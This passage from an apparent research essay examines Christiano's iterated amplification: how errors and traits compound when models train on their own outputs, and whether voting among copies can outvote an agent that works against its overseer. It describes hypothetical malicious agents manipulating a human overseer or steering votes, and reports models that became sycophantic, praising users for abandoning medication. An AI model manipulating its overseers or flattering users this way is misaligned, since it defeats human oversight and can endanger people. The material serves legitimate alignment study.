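In a later discussion with Armstrong, Christiano replied that he means something stronger by preserving alignment. In his sense, an aligned model must take no unaligned actions, and it must also evaluate its successor in a way that keeps the successor aligned, including in how the successor evaluates the next model. Armstrong agreed that this property could pass along the whole chain, but he found it much less intuitive that people could establish it in the first model.

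A commenter on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* adds that each model in Christiano's scheme is supposed to learn corrigibility rather than the user's values, and that corrigibility may tolerate more error. Slightly wrong values give a model an incentive to manipulate H into accepting them, while it would presumably take a larger error to make a corrigible model manipulate H. The commenter warns that this advantage may not be real. Christiano saw many possible problems with his appeal to corrigibility, but he didn't see why inconsistent human values would be one of them.

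If corrigibility works this way, it should keep k low for errors that threaten human control, but it's less clear that it would do so for errors in the weight given to principles.

### Yudkowsky's doubt about the chain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's challenge with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky thinks an exact imitation of a good person would be valuable because it would have the person's good qualities even where nobody can test for them. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly uses the computer's memory to send phone signals. It's easy to check that the program solves the cube but hard to check that it does nothing else. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer wouldn't add the hidden function.

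But Christiano doesn't expect exact imitation, so Yudkowsky wants to know how fast the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse. He thinks this depends on how the copy differs from the original. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower would still be fairly safe, but one that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human could have any flaw that people can't detect.

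Yudkowsky uses D for the imperfection a scheme allows. A D-imitation copies people, and a DD-imitation copies a system made of D-imitations, so A[10] would need ten Ds. Before he took a practical interest in the method, he would want to believe that both D-imitations and DD-imitations reliably preserve the goodness of the original people. His point about kinds of inexactness also applies to philosophy, because a model that reasons like H but misses some subtleties poses a different risk from one that leans towards principles in every round.

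Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argues that harmful behaviour comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that search for ways to achieve some unwanted result. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. The copies can then be quite poor. He expects them to "mess up all over the place", but wants a less intelligent copy to be no less safe. The plan depends on solving two problems he considers hard: giving a smarter overseer enough insight into a model to recognize harmful side effects, and making models reliable even in the worst case. He says that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

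Yudkowsky uses another example to question whether repeated amplification leads anywhere good. He imagines a neural network whose Go moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, and then runs on from there. If the original network wouldn't become arbitrarily good by running longer, this shortcut won't change that, and there is no outside measure to show that it has stopped improving. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he doesn't think this is a strong objection because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. Whether they would do so on philosophical questions is part of the dispute.

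Yudkowsky is also sceptical of inductive chains in general. He compares them to a system in which voters elect representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who elect others slightly smarter again, and so on to the top. It's not clear that this would produce an honest government. If people know how to stop representatives from exploiting voters, they could do it directly, and if they don't, adding more levels won't help.

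Christiano partly agrees. Any safe amplification method could probably also produce a safe AI without the chain, using an enormous amount of computation, and he takes this as a good reason to expect the method to be hard to find. But, as in his reply to Dai, he expects the chain to make the method practical, just as AlphaGo Zero needed repeated training to get strong play from a procedure that would need unlimited computation to play perfectly. The chain also means designers never have to make a very powerful system safe all at once, because they always have a trusted system nearly as capable as the one they are training.

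Smaller steps require more rounds, and each round is another chance to lose some essential property. If each round preserves the property with probability 99.9%, the property has about a 98% chance of surviving 20 rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Larger steps would reduce the number of rounds but widen the gap between each model and whoever has to check it.

Christiano's reply works best against dangerous aims, which may be rare enough to search for and exclude. It works less well against small errors of judgment, and he lists errors "amplified by amplification" among the problems that might defeat his approach. In the invented case, A[11] has no harmful aim and contains no hidden search for a bad result. It meets the condition Christiano wants to preserve from round to round, but its verdict on the copy is the opposite of H's.

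## What happens when models are trained on their own outputs for many rounds?

Researchers have run many experiments in which a model learns from its own answers, mostly on puzzles and other tasks where they can check the results. A few of these experiments show how much error each round adds.

### The first test of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on a small transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. They used five kinds of puzzle, each of which supplied some facts and asked questions about them. In one, the model was given the one-way links between 64 points and had to say how many links separate one point from another. In another, it had to say where an item ended up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items was repeated up to 63 times. The other tasks were tracing a variable through a chain of definitions, adding up a function's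 values over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

A hand-written program stood in for H. To find where an item goes after 40 shuffles, the program asked the model where it goes after 20, then asked where an item in that place goes after another 20. The program could also look up single facts, which were always correct.

For comparison, they trained a model directly on the correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The expert program supplied only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

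The shuffling task is a good test for compounding errors. Reaching 32 or more shuffles takes five levels of doubling, and each answer depends on two answers from the level below, so k is about 2. If imitation added a fresh error of 1% at every level, about 27% of the answers at the top would be wrong. Accuracy did fall at each level, with the model always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that system slightly less accurate than the model one level down. But a network that has learned an exact rule makes no fresh errors, however large k is, and there is no such rule to learn for personal identity.

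Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their experiments, which "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They chose puzzles with known answers so that they could measure success, although the method is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. They also picked the training questions so that every subquestion would come up often enough for the model to learn it. A designer working with real questions would have to find a way to do the same.

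### Error per round in a recent counterpart

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, come closest to repeating this test with recent models, and they report the error in each round. Their model answers the parts of a problem, a rule joins the answers, and the researchers then train the model to give the joined answer directly. The next round uses the improved model on larger problems. The researchers specify how to split each problem, but no person takes part in the rounds themselves.

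In one task, the model finds a route through a chain of rooms. It starts with single rooms, and each round adds one more room, up to 13. In the first round, 99.1% of the joined routes were correct, and in the twelfth, 93.8% were. The share of wrong routes rose by about half a percentage point per round on average, so errors accumulated gradually.

The quality of the first model made a large difference. In a comparison averaged over three runs, Shin and colleagues found these shares of wrong routes among the training examples:

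| First model's accuracy on one room | Wrong routes, 2 rooms | Wrong routes, 13 rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 95.0% | 10.3% | 32.2% |
| 90.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% |

Every wrong route contained a wrong piece, and the joining rule never repaired one. Even so, errors grew more slowly than the number of rooms would suggest. If a model solved 95.0% of single rooms and its errors were independent, 49% of its 13-room routes would contain a mistake, compared with the 32.2% in the table. One likely reason is that every round also repeated the training on single rooms, which didn't depend on the model's own earlier answers.

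Copying caused more error than joining. After the last round, the strongest model solved only 47.0% of the 13-room test grids when it answered directly, although about 94% of the routes it had trained on at that size were correct. The original model, with no further training, got 76.5% right when it solved the rooms one at a time and the rule joined its answers. The training routes could stay accurate because they were made by joining answers to smaller grids, on which the model was more reliable. But the distilled model had the full imitation error when used alone.

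Errors carried over less completely when the model itself combined the intermediate answers. Shin and colleagues also trained language models on factual questions that take two to four steps, such as when the person who issued a proclamation died. In the last step, the model answered the original question with its earlier answers available. In the third round, 70.5% of the answers the largest model produced this way were correct, and for more than half of these, at least one intermediate answer differed from the reference. Some of those intermediate answers were probably right but worded differently. Others were presumably mistakes from which the model recovered in the last step, as H might by redoing part of the weighing. The model also went wrong most often in the last step.

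### Correct parts and a wrong whole

Joining correct answers can give an incorrect one. In their addition task, Shin and colleagues split long numbers into blocks, had the model add each block, and wrote the sums side by side. For 1133 + 2244, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, which correctly give 3377. But for 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which give 33105 instead of 3405 because this method can't carry a digit from one block to the next.

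As the numbers got longer, carries became more common, and the share of correct training answers fell from 38.0% in the first round to 3.2% in the last. More accurate addition within the blocks wouldn't have helped. Discarding every sum with a carry between blocks kept more than 96% of the training answers correct, and the resulting model could also solve sums with such carries.

The carry corresponds to the loss d(HCH, R), because a verdict on the copy may depend on something a person would notice only by considering both accounts of identity together. Shin and colleagues knew which sums to discard because they knew how addition works, but nobody knows which philosophical questions will have separate subanswers that mislead.

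On a third task, the model had high average accuracy but failed on one kind of string. It had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The rule compared the longest run in each half and took the longer, so it missed any run that crossed the join. The final model was right on 97.6% of strings of 11 to 83 symbols, but its accuracy was close to zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run within a half. Further rounds couldn't fix this, because no training answer contained a run that long. Similarly, a model could do well on a broad test of philosophical questions and still fail on those that require an idea none of its earlier answers contained.

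### Learning without splitting the problem

Some models can learn to solve harder problems from their own answers, without decomposing them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer problems slightly harder than those it had trained on, added the answers to its training data, and repeated this many times. A model initially trained on numbers of up to 16 digits learned to add numbers of more than 100 digits when the digits were written in reverse order, which makes addition easier for a transformer.

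With digits in the normal order, the same procedure broke down after a few rounds. Each model's wrong answers made the next model worse, so it produced more of them. Lee and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short. Once they discarded the short answers, the model kept improving for 60 rounds and stayed above 98% accuracy on numbers of up to 70 digits. Shin and colleagues tried this approach with models that were initially accurate only up to eight digits. In 16 rounds, those models learned to add nine-digit numbers but got no further. With joined answers, the same models reached 23 digits in eight rounds.

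Multiplication needed a different filter, so Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and compared their answers. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average. They made different mistakes, so they rarely agreed on a wrong answer. When at least four of the five gave the same answer, it was right 93.3% of the time.

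Voting among repeated answers from a single model offers less protection. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes training a model on mathematics problems, treating its most common answer as the correct one. Early on, this improved the model about as much as training on the true answers, and performance peaked at roughly double its starting level. Longer training could make performance collapse. The paper suggests using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training before that happens.

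*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains one way such training fails. If the most common answer is wrong, training rewards the model for giving that answer and not correct ones. The wrong answer then wins the next vote by a larger margin and becomes harder to dislodge. Wrong majorities were much more frequent on difficult problems. Voting therefore amplifies a shared error, and philosophy has no set of known answers to show when training should stop.

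### Model collapse

The best-known warning about repeated self-training is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). According to *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model's performance declines as it trains on its own output, and it can lose information about the original data.

Models trained this way can easily lose variety. If a model gives an unusual answer 1% of the time and its successor trains on 100 of its outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains that answer. The successor may then stop giving it, in which case later models will have no examples to learn it from. On the copy question, one such answer might be that identity isn't what matters, the view H reached after years of reflection in the invented case.

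Later work showed that mixing real data with the generated data can prevent collapse. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites two such papers from 2024, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Dohmatob and colleagues. In iterated amplification, the nearest thing to real data is whatever H decides without relying on the copies.

### Do a model's tendencies grow?

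Collapse is a general loss of quality, whereas drift in philosophical judgment might look more like a particular tendency that gets stronger each round. Roe and colleagues tested directly for this kind of strengthening. The word "idempotent" in their title describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

They gave models one of seven traits: a gushing mysticism they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, a general misalignment that showed up as harmful advice, and pessimism about the shares of the chip maker NVIDIA. Each model then produced training data for the next. After every cycle, a separate language model scored the answers to 12 questions for the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues say that a trait was amplified if its score at cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above the score of the first model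 with the trait. (This has nothing to do with the amplification step in Christiano's scheme.)

Models were trained in three ways. The first two were imitating chat answers and imitating free-standing documents. The third was direct preference optimization, which gives a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always liked the latest version best.

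| Training | Each cycle starts from | What happened to the traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating chat answers | the initial model | mostly faded or held steady |
| Imitating documents | the initial model | grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Imitating documents | the previous model | no significant growth |
| Preferring the latest answers | the initial model | mostly no growth |
| Preferring the latest answers | the previous model | grew in most tests |

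The few cases of growth under imitation were fragile. The lucky trait grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40, but it almost disappeared by cycle 6 when the first model trained on 26. Roe and colleagues took several cases of growth in chat models and repeated them with new random choices. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the same first model, but in one of 170 when they retrained that model as well. Larger training sets made traits last longer without making them stronger, and bliss stayed at about the same level for at least 20 cycles.

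In preference training without restarts, by contrast, bliss and lucky grew a lot, in some runs until they reached an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Growth also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back, which is only slightly older than the model that produced the preferred answers. Roe and colleagues point out that a difference between two such models that is too small to affect the trait score can still push the next model further in the same direction.

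Other researchers have found that biases can grow when models train on their own outputs. Roe and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a political bias in GPT-2, an early language model, grew stronger as the model trained repeatedly on its own political documents. They also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues (2024) that a learner's initial biases must grow in a simplified theoretical model of repeated learning. Roe and colleagues used larger and newer models and a wider range of traits, so their results are probably a better guide to current systems. But they implanted the traits they studied, and a model that loses an implanted trait might still strengthen one it had from the beginning.

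### What a restart removes

Suppose one cycle of preference training raises a trait by 5 points above its starting level. After ten cycles, the trait is 50 points higher if each model is trained from the previous one. If each model is instead trained from the initial one, the trait is about 5 points higher each time, because restarting discards the increases stored in the previous model's weights. The increase can still grow somewhat at first, because the preferred answers come from a model that already has the trait. In the only restarted setting where Roe and colleagues saw growth, it stopped after the second cycle.

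Under imitation, a restarted model has to learn the trait again from its predecessor's outputs. If it learns 90% of the trait each cycle, about 12% is left after 20 cycles, whereas learning all of it would keep the trait at its original level. A larger training set probably brings the share learned closer to 100%, which would explain why more data preserved bliss without increasing it.

Restarts don't fully explain the difference between imitation and preference training, because Roe and colleagues also found no growth when they trained one small model on documents without restarting. Growth seems to require both a consistent push in one direction and weights that carry over from round to round, so that the changes can add up.

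Starting A[n+1] from a fresh base model in every round would remove whatever had built up in the weights of A[n], but A[n+1] would still train on answers that A[n] had helped to produce. Bliss survived 20 cycles through outputs alone, so a restart by itself can't be expected to bring k close to zero. H would still have to correct the errors in the answers.

The reassuring results apply best when models copy answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use a reward learned from the amplified system, which would be closer to preference training. If training favored the amplified answers over the model's own in every round, it would strengthen whatever distinguishes the two. That includes better reasoning, but could also include a habit of citing more principles.

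### Changes that leave a model coherent

When imitation did make a trait grow, the model usually got worse in obvious ways. By its final cycles, the lucky model scored near the maximum, but its answers were mostly rows of emojis. Models trained for hopelessness got stuck repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues think this loss of coherence naturally limits growth, because a broken model is easy to notice and of little use.

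Loss of coherence was a weaker brake in other cases. Some sycophantic models remained fluent while they praised users for giving up medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Under continuous preference training, which Roe and colleagues consider the most worrying setting they tested, coherence scores usually stayed fairly high, although sentences became much shorter.

A shift in philosophical judgment might not trigger the brake. In the invented case, a rise of 0.11 in the weight on principles is enough to reverse the verdict on the copy, but it would not make the model's sentences shorter or its arguments harder to follow. The 15-point rule is strict because the scores are noisy, which is sensible in a search for large changes. But the rise here is 11 points on a 100-point scale, so a trait that moved this far would not count as amplified.

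Even a slow drift in bliss of one point per cycle would have added 20 points over the longest runs, which lasted 20 cycles, and Roe and colleagues saw nothing like that. So repeated imitation doesn't automatically push every trait in a constant direction. The result doesn't show whether imitation shifts the balance between principles and intuitions, because the scores measure how strongly a trait shows in replies to short requests for advice, and a model can keep the same tone while its arguments get worse.

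### Influences that nobody can see in the answers

Reading the training answers may not reveal everything a model learns from them. Roe and colleagues cite Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that one model can transmit a belief to another through data that never explicitly mentions it. They also cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which training a model on a narrow subject changed its behaviour much more broadly. If philosophical leanings can spread in these ways, A[n+1] might absorb some of A[n]'s views on personal identity from answers about transit systems. H could then check every answer about the scanned copy and still miss part of the influence.

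None of these experiments includes a person working with the models, so they can't show how much H would correct or how H might change. Qiu and colleagues (2025), cited by Roe and colleagues, propose that models can influence what people believe, and that those beliefs then enter the training data of later models. Over many rounds, H would spend days reading what the copies write about personal identity, and might slowly come to weigh the two accounts as the copies do. H would then catch fewer of the copies' errors, and comparing a new model's answers with H's would no longer show how far both had moved.

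## Can reliability be restored at every round?

In 2016 Christiano proposed adding a step to every round to restore reliability. This step, which he called reliability amplification, combines several copies of an agent that usually works into a group that fails less often. He thought any version of his scheme based on imitation would need it, because reliability otherwise falls each time amplification makes the system more capable. If the step didn't work well, he expected that cascading failures might make it unworkable to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

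He has drastic failures in mind. When H draws an agent, there is a probability 1 − ε that it behaves well on every input and a probability ε that it works against H. The problem is to combine several draws into a group of similar ability that fails with probability much smaller than ε.

### Three agents and a vote

For a single decision, Christiano's scheme draws three agents. They talk for a while, and each proposes an answer. Each agent then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

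Suppose the question is whether the scanned copy is the woman, and one of the three agents wants to mislead H. The two honest agents propose "no, because there could be two copies" and "yes, as long as there is only one". They disagree, but each can see that the other's answer is a serious attempt, so each approves both answers, giving each answer at least two approvals. The misleading answer gets only its own agent's approval, so the group gives an honest answer.

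The group fails if at least two of the three agents are bad, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or 3ε² − 2ε³. With ε at 1%, this is about 0.03%, so the group fails roughly 34 times less often than one agent. When ε is small, the failure rate is close to 3ε², which is why Christiano says it can fall from ε to the order of ε².

That is the best case. The probability that exactly one of the three agents is bad is about 3ε. If the honest agents couldn't tell which proposals to trust, a random choice would pick the bad one a third of the time, so the group would fail with probability about ε, just like a single agent. The group is therefore more reliable than a single agent only if honest agents recognize good proposals more often than chance.

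A group of three agents doesn't have to stop a lone bad member every time. If the bad agent gets its way 10% of the time instead of 33%, the failure rate falls from ε to about 0.3ε. Having three such groups vote in the same way lowers the rate to 0.09ε with nine agents, and a third layer lowers it to 0.027ε with 27. Christiano thought a reduction by some constant factor was more likely than the full drop to ε².

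### Sticking to a plan

Most work takes more than one decision, and a fresh vote at each step isn't enough to keep it reliable. Suppose three agents are writing a long discussion of personal identity for H. One wants to defend the bodily account, another to repair the memory account, and the third to argue that identity matters less than people think. Each proposes an opening that fits its own plan. Once the group picks one, only the agent who proposed it knows how the argument is supposed to continue. If that agent later fails, the others can't take over, so the group again depends on a single agent.

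Christiano therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the group can develop together any plan or private notes that one agent could develop alone, in a form that the others can continue from. It would also be enough if any two agents could share a plan, provided that the third could settle a later dispute between them. This is a demanding requirement in philosophy, because a plan for an argument often rests on a hunch about where the argument will lead, and a hunch is as hard to pass on as the translator's knowledge in Dai's example.

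### Gaining more ability than the vote costs

Voting also makes the agents less capable, because they spend time arguing and criticizing each other's proposals instead of working on the question. For Christiano's approach to work, the two kinds of amplification together must increase both ability and reliability overall.

Suppose each capability step raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. Each reliability step lowers ability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. After a capability steps and b reliability steps, ability has risen and the failure rate has fallen if:

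aΔ′ − bΔ > 0

a·log R′ − b·log R < 0

The ratio b/a must therefore be greater than log R′/log R and less than Δ′/Δ. There is such a ratio only if:

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

Ability and reliability can both improve only if amplification adds more ability than is lost through the votes needed to restore reliability. Suppose amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10, and each vote halves it but lowers ability by one unit. Undoing one amplification's effect on the failure rate then takes about 3.3 votes. If each amplification adds 4 units of ability, two amplifications and seven votes raise ability by 1 unit and multiply the failure rate by 100/128, so both improve. If each adds only 3 units, no combination improves both.

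Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". The condition is easier to meet in the best case, where a vote turns a failure rate of ε into 3ε². R is then 1/(3ε), so voting becomes more effective as failures become rarer, and a small enough ε satisfies the condition whatever the other quantities are. But people make mistakes and training is imprecise, so ε can't be arbitrarily small.

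### How much fresh error the vote can absorb

Take the best case and suppose that amplification multiplies the failure rate by 10, since each answer relies on ten subanswers. H obtains three amplified answers and the group votes on them, which turns a failure rate of p into about 3p². Distillation then adds a fresh failure rate δ. Over a full round:

e[n+1] = 3(10·e[n])² + δ = 300·e[n]² + δ

The failure rate stays constant when e = 300e² + δ. The smaller solution is:

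e = (1 − √(1 − 1200δ))/600

This is a real number only if δ is at most 1/1200, or about 0.083%. (Without the approximations, the limit is about 0.086%.) Below the limit the failure rate settles, and above it there is nowhere for it to settle:

| Round | Failure rate with δ = 0.05% | Failure rate with δ = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.050% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.061% | 0.18% |
| 10 | 0.061% | 0.35% |
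| 12 | 0.061% | 0.73% |
| 14 | 0.061% | 8.8% |

Without any vote, a δ of 0.05% would make more than half the answers bad by the fourth round, so voting is a powerful repair when its assumptions hold. But the table also shows that a slightly excessive δ would be hard to notice. Between rounds 4 and 5, the failure rate in the right-hand column rises by less than 0.02 percentage points, so an observer might conclude that it was levelling off.

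Even with δ at 0.05%, the failure rate keeps rising if one unusually bad round pushes it above about 0.27%, the equation's second solution.

The timing of the vote also matters. If the agents vote on each of the ten subanswers before H combines them, the failure rate becomes 10 × 3e² + δ, or 30e² + δ. This raises the limit on δ tenfold, to about 0.83%, and voting at either point takes thirty subanswers. In Christiano's own code, voting also comes before the work is split up. But the agents then have to judge every fragment, including ones whose importance only shows in the complete argument.

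Training by reward instead of imitation already gives some protection against overseer errors. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent should still avoid anything the overseer strongly dislikes. This helps prevent disasters but helps much less with philosophical judgment, where the better of two answers may be better by less than 0.01.

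### Good answers that don't match

In ordinary computing, engineers can run a calculation three times and take the majority result, because correct runs all give the same number. Open questions may have many acceptable answers, so good answers may not match. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and 1 bad one, with each agent picking among the 100 at random. If agents with good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, they can't single out the bad one, and the failure rate can't fall below 1% no matter how many agents take part.

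*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a result with the same structure. All the options but one are good, and how often each option is proposed doesn't depend on which one is bad. Suppose a judge must choose between options 7 and 12. If 7 is bad, the judge should prefer 12, and if 12 is bad, it should prefer 7. But the judge sees the same evidence in both cases, so it can't do better than chance in both. More proposals won't help, because they contain no information about which option is bad. The judge needs some other source of information, such as a test, a proof checker or relevant knowledge.

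Approval voting helps to the extent that agents can recognize a good answer they wouldn't have given. On the copy question, a firm believer in the bodily account would have to approve a careful defence of the memory account and reject a careless one. Philosophy teachers try to do this when they grade essays they disagree with.

### A bad agent that is smarter than the others

The scheme also requires the agents to have roughly equal abilities. Christiano's extreme case is a discussion between two friendly humans and one malicious superintelligence, which would probably get its way even though it is outnumbered. Drawing three agents instead of one raises the chance that a bad one takes part from ε to about 3ε.

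A bad agent can sway the outcome without winning approval for its own proposal. In the example above, it could vote for whichever honest proposal suited it better, and that proposal would win with three approvals to two. If the honest agents are as capable as the bad one, they can compensate by preferring the better proposal. But a much smarter bad agent could pick the proposal with a flaw too subtle for the others to see.

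Copies of the same model are at least likely to be similarly capable, but their similarity casts doubt on another assumption, that the agents fail independently.

### Errors that every copy makes

One reader asked Christiano whether the method relied on independent results, since combining three identical agents would not help. Christiano said it did. He defines a good agent as one that is good on every input, so the method deals with agents that occasionally go wrong at random. Security amplification addresses inputs that make all the agents fail.

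Another reader noticed that voting makes things worse on questions where an agent is very likely to fail. This reader also wondered where random failures would come from. One would expect a particular input to trigger a bad reaction, so if all the inputs were small enough to be safe, it was hard to see why any failures would remain. Christiano's one-day-in-a-million example doesn't explain this. The reader suggested that if techniques for making models reliable in the worst case worked perfectly, reliability amplification would be unnecessary.

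Imitation errors often don't fit Christiano's definition. In the invented case of the drifting weight, three copies of A[11] would all give the opposite of H's verdict. None of them is working against H, so there is no bad agent for the others to outvote.

A failure rate can have an independent part and a shared part. In the calculation above, voting holds the independent part at 0.061%. Suppose all copies also fail together on 0.01% of questions. Voting doesn't reduce this shared part, so amplification raises it to 0.1%, then 1%, then 10%. After three rounds, nearly all the failures are shared, even if distillation adds none. H can slow this only by catching the errors.

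CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, illustrates reliability amplification with three copies of one language model that diagnose the same patient. If two or more agree, their diagnosis counts as more reliable. Agreement does help with errors that vary from one run to the next, but if the model has learned something false about the disease, all three copies will probably repeat it. CeSIA also suggests checking the result with a different algorithm, which is more promising if that algorithm doesn't share the error.

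### When more voters make it worse

The idea that voting improves reliability goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists several extensions. One covers approval voting, provided that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one. Another requires only that the voters' average reliability exceed one half. This average is taken over voters who face the same question, so it isn't enough for them to be right on most questions.

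Suppose each copy gets a certain question wrong 60% of the time. The majority of three copies gets it wrong with probability 3(0.6²)(0.4) + 0.6³, or 64.8%. With 101 copies, it is wrong about 98% of the time.

A low average error rate can hide questions that copies usually get wrong. Suppose copies are wrong 60% of the time on a tenth of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest, so a single copy is wrong 6.9% of the time. A majority vote of three copies lowers this to 6.5%, because it removes almost all the errors on the easy questions. With 101 copies, the error rate rises to 9.8%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the hard questions.

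*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right, which is 10% in the example. If shared circumstances never push a voter's chance of being right below one half, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

*Odds Law* also gives a way to count how many independent voters a group is worth, judging by how much its vote varies. If the correlation between any two voters is γ, then n voters are worth:

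n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred votes reduce variance only as much as about nine independent votes would, and no number of votes can do better than ten independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same variance and recommends examining the reasoning behind answers rather than counting the answers.

The jury theorem also has a part about finite groups, which says roughly that larger groups do better. Karge and Rudolph (2022) show that in their approval voting setting, this part fails for arbitrarily large numbers of voters. The theorem's guarantee as the number of voters approaches infinity does not cover a group of three.

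### How much error models share in practice

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random from shared errors in rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model varied independently around the model's average for a question, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032, so averaging repeated samples can remove this random error. But the averages were also wrong, and different models erred in the same direction on the same questions. Across 105 pairs of models, the errors in these averages had a mean correlation of 0.827, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme cases. In one comparison, pooling 15 models didn't reduce this bias at all, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four. Mistakes in the answer key accounted for little of the effect.

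The pattern was similar on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote didn't always select it.

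Using models from different developers may help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found cases, on questions about images, in which related models outvoted the best model when it was right. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did not detect a difference in shared errors between models of the same family and others, so the benefit of variety probably depends on the task. If greater accuracy does make models' errors more alike, voting would become less useful in later rounds, when there is more accumulated error to remove.

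All these tests had an answer key. The shared errors of several models on personal identity would look just like agreement.

### Proposing a good answer and recognizing it

Majority voting relies on good answers being common. A selector that compares the answers can find a good one even when few copies gave it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues studied how much this kind of selection can improve results without retraining the model. They distinguish coverage errors, where none of the candidates is useful, from identification errors, where a useful candidate exists but the selector chooses something else.

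In their procedure, a model proposes N candidates for the next step. Critics reject candidates that look wrong, and a comparator then judges the remaining ones in pairs, several times for each pair. The candidate that wins the most pairs goes through. Let a be the chance that a proposal is useful, b the chance that a critic rejects a useless one, and ½ + σ the chance that the comparator prefers a useful candidate to a useless one. If critics never reject useful candidates and repeated judgments are independent, then with J checks per candidate and V comparisons per pair:

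failure rate ≤ (1 − a)^N + N²(1 − b)^J · exp(−2Vσ²)

The term (1 − a)^N bounds the coverage error. If 30% of proposals are useful, the probability that none is useful is 5.8% with eight proposals and 0.3% with sixteen. The rest of the expression bounds the identification error, which falls exponentially with the number of checks and comparisons. The selector can therefore be quite poor, as long as σ is above zero.

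But a weak selector needs many repetitions. With eight candidates and no critics, this formula guarantees an identification error below 1% after about 110 comparisons per pair if the comparator is right 70% of the time. At 60% it takes about 440, and at 55% about 1,750. If σ is zero, repetition doesn't help, and if σ is negative, it makes the wrong choice more likely.

Coverage can also have a limit that more sampling can't remove. If the model has no chance of producing a useful answer to some questions, asking it again won't help, and adding other models helps only if they can answer those questions. For example, if copying has left A[n] unable to express the idea that identity isn't what matters, even a perfect judge couldn't choose that idea from A[n]'s answers.

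The results were good on tasks with clear answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, a small model solved 67.0% in one attempt. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%, and the selector reached 76.4% without seeing the tests that decided the score. In 89% of the cases where it still failed, no correct attempt was available. Results for three other sets of eight candidates show how much depends on the selector:

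| Task | One attempt | Simple rule | Selector | At least one correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard mathematics problems (MATH) | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| Software, using the model Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% |

The simple rule was a majority vote in mathematics. In software, where it beat the selector, the rule chose the attempt whose text was most similar to the others. A comparator that tended to prefer worse attempts could do more harm than choosing at random.

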